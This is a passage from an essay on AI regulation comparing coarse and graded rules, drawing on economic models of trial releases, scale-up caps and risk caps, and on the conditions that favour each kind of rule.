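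Abaluck grants that forecasts of the risk under alternative policies would, in principle, be more relevant to the decision, because they would show how much a filter or a pause would reduce the danger. But such forecasts depend heavily on the details of each policy, so Abaluck prefers the simpler forecast as a signal that some action is necessary. The audit would then have to find the right action. The proposal is most useful as a warning that the company can't suppress, and less useful for choosing among responses.

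### Economic models of graded limits

Economists have studied whether regulators should instead limit a technology by degrees. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that expects less harm than society does and a regulator that can't observe the developer's beliefs.

If everyone agreed about the risk, the regulator could make the developer pay for any harm. But an optimistic developer underestimates what it will have to pay, so it releases too much. A tax based on expected harm could correct for this if the regulator knew how optimistic the developer was. But if asked, the developer would pretend to be more pessimistic than it is to lower its tax.

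Guerreiro and colleagues find that a two-stage rule solves the problem. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows a full release. Otherwise it limits the developer to a trial with a certain number of users, and then either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. If the developer can't reverse a release, there is no trial stage, and the regulator either allows or forbids the release.

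In the model, the size of the trial can be finely adjusted, but the final choice is between full release and no release, because benefit and harm both grow in proportion to the number of users. A partial release, such as the random 10% release in the running example, is therefore worthwhile only for the information it provides. A targeted release that cuts harm more than benefit could justify a middle option even at the final stage.

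The result also depends on evaluating outcomes by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is right about the risk and the regulator is too pessimistic, the rule will block useful systems. In an earlier version of the paper, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2023) found that neither approval nor liability was sufficient alone, and recommended combining compulsory testing with liability when testing is cheap. Both versions keep compulsory testing for risky systems.

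Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a more flexible rule, an adjustable cap on how fast a firm can scale up a technology. They assume that the technology is either good or bad, and that the firm gives relatively more weight to large gains, or less to large harms, than society does. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale up the technology itself, using only the information it has. The firm pays no penalty below the cap and may never exceed it.

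Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, this cap is the only rule that both has the best worst-case guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it. Anthropic's promise to pause failed a similar test, because the company no longer wanted to keep the promise as the trigger approached. The cap avoids this problem by changing as the regulator learns. That makes it a fine-grained rule, but the firm still has no discretion to exceed it at any moment. They leave open where to set the cap, who should decide, and how to monitor and enforce it.

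A cap on risk may also be impossible to meet on time. Gan considers a regulator that promises both to limit the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay AI progress by no more than a year. In a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research. Bringing the risk down would take at least 17 months even if the company used all its computing for safety.

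The schedule allows 30 months in total, so the regulator can keep both its promised cap on risk and its promised date only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. Nobody has measured this productivity. If it is below 57%, the regulator will have to either delay longer to keep the cap or accept more risk to keep the date.

### Conditions that favour each side

The case for coarse rules is strongest when the developer's interests differ sharply from the public's. In the example at the start of this section, the developer made poor use of a guarded release because it bore only 10% of the harm. If it bore more than about 16%, it would withhold the model after an alarm. At some still larger share, it would also choose a guarded release after an all-clear, as the regulator's rule requires. Liability could therefore make discretion much safer if the developer could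 afford to pay and judged the risk correctly.

Better estimates strengthen the case for graded responses. A developer that knows a risk only to within a factor of ten should rely on a few robust responses, usually including a middle option that works tolerably well across a wide range of risks.

Outsiders must also be able to check whatever the rule depends on. A regulator with good access to a company could enforce different protections for different users and topics. Rival governments with little access to each other's laboratories may be able to agree only on something they can observe, such as whether a large data centre is training a model. That rule would be cruder, but each government could tell whether the other was obeying it.

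If a danger could grow within days, a pause agreed in advance is safer than a long discussion about the ideal response. But a rule tied to a particular test can become outdated within a year or two, as the Carnegie Endowment paper warned. A regulator could fix the emergency response and who may order it, while updating the tests as models change. It could also use a coarse rule to stop work and a more detailed one to restart it, because the pause gives it time to find out which protections the model needs.
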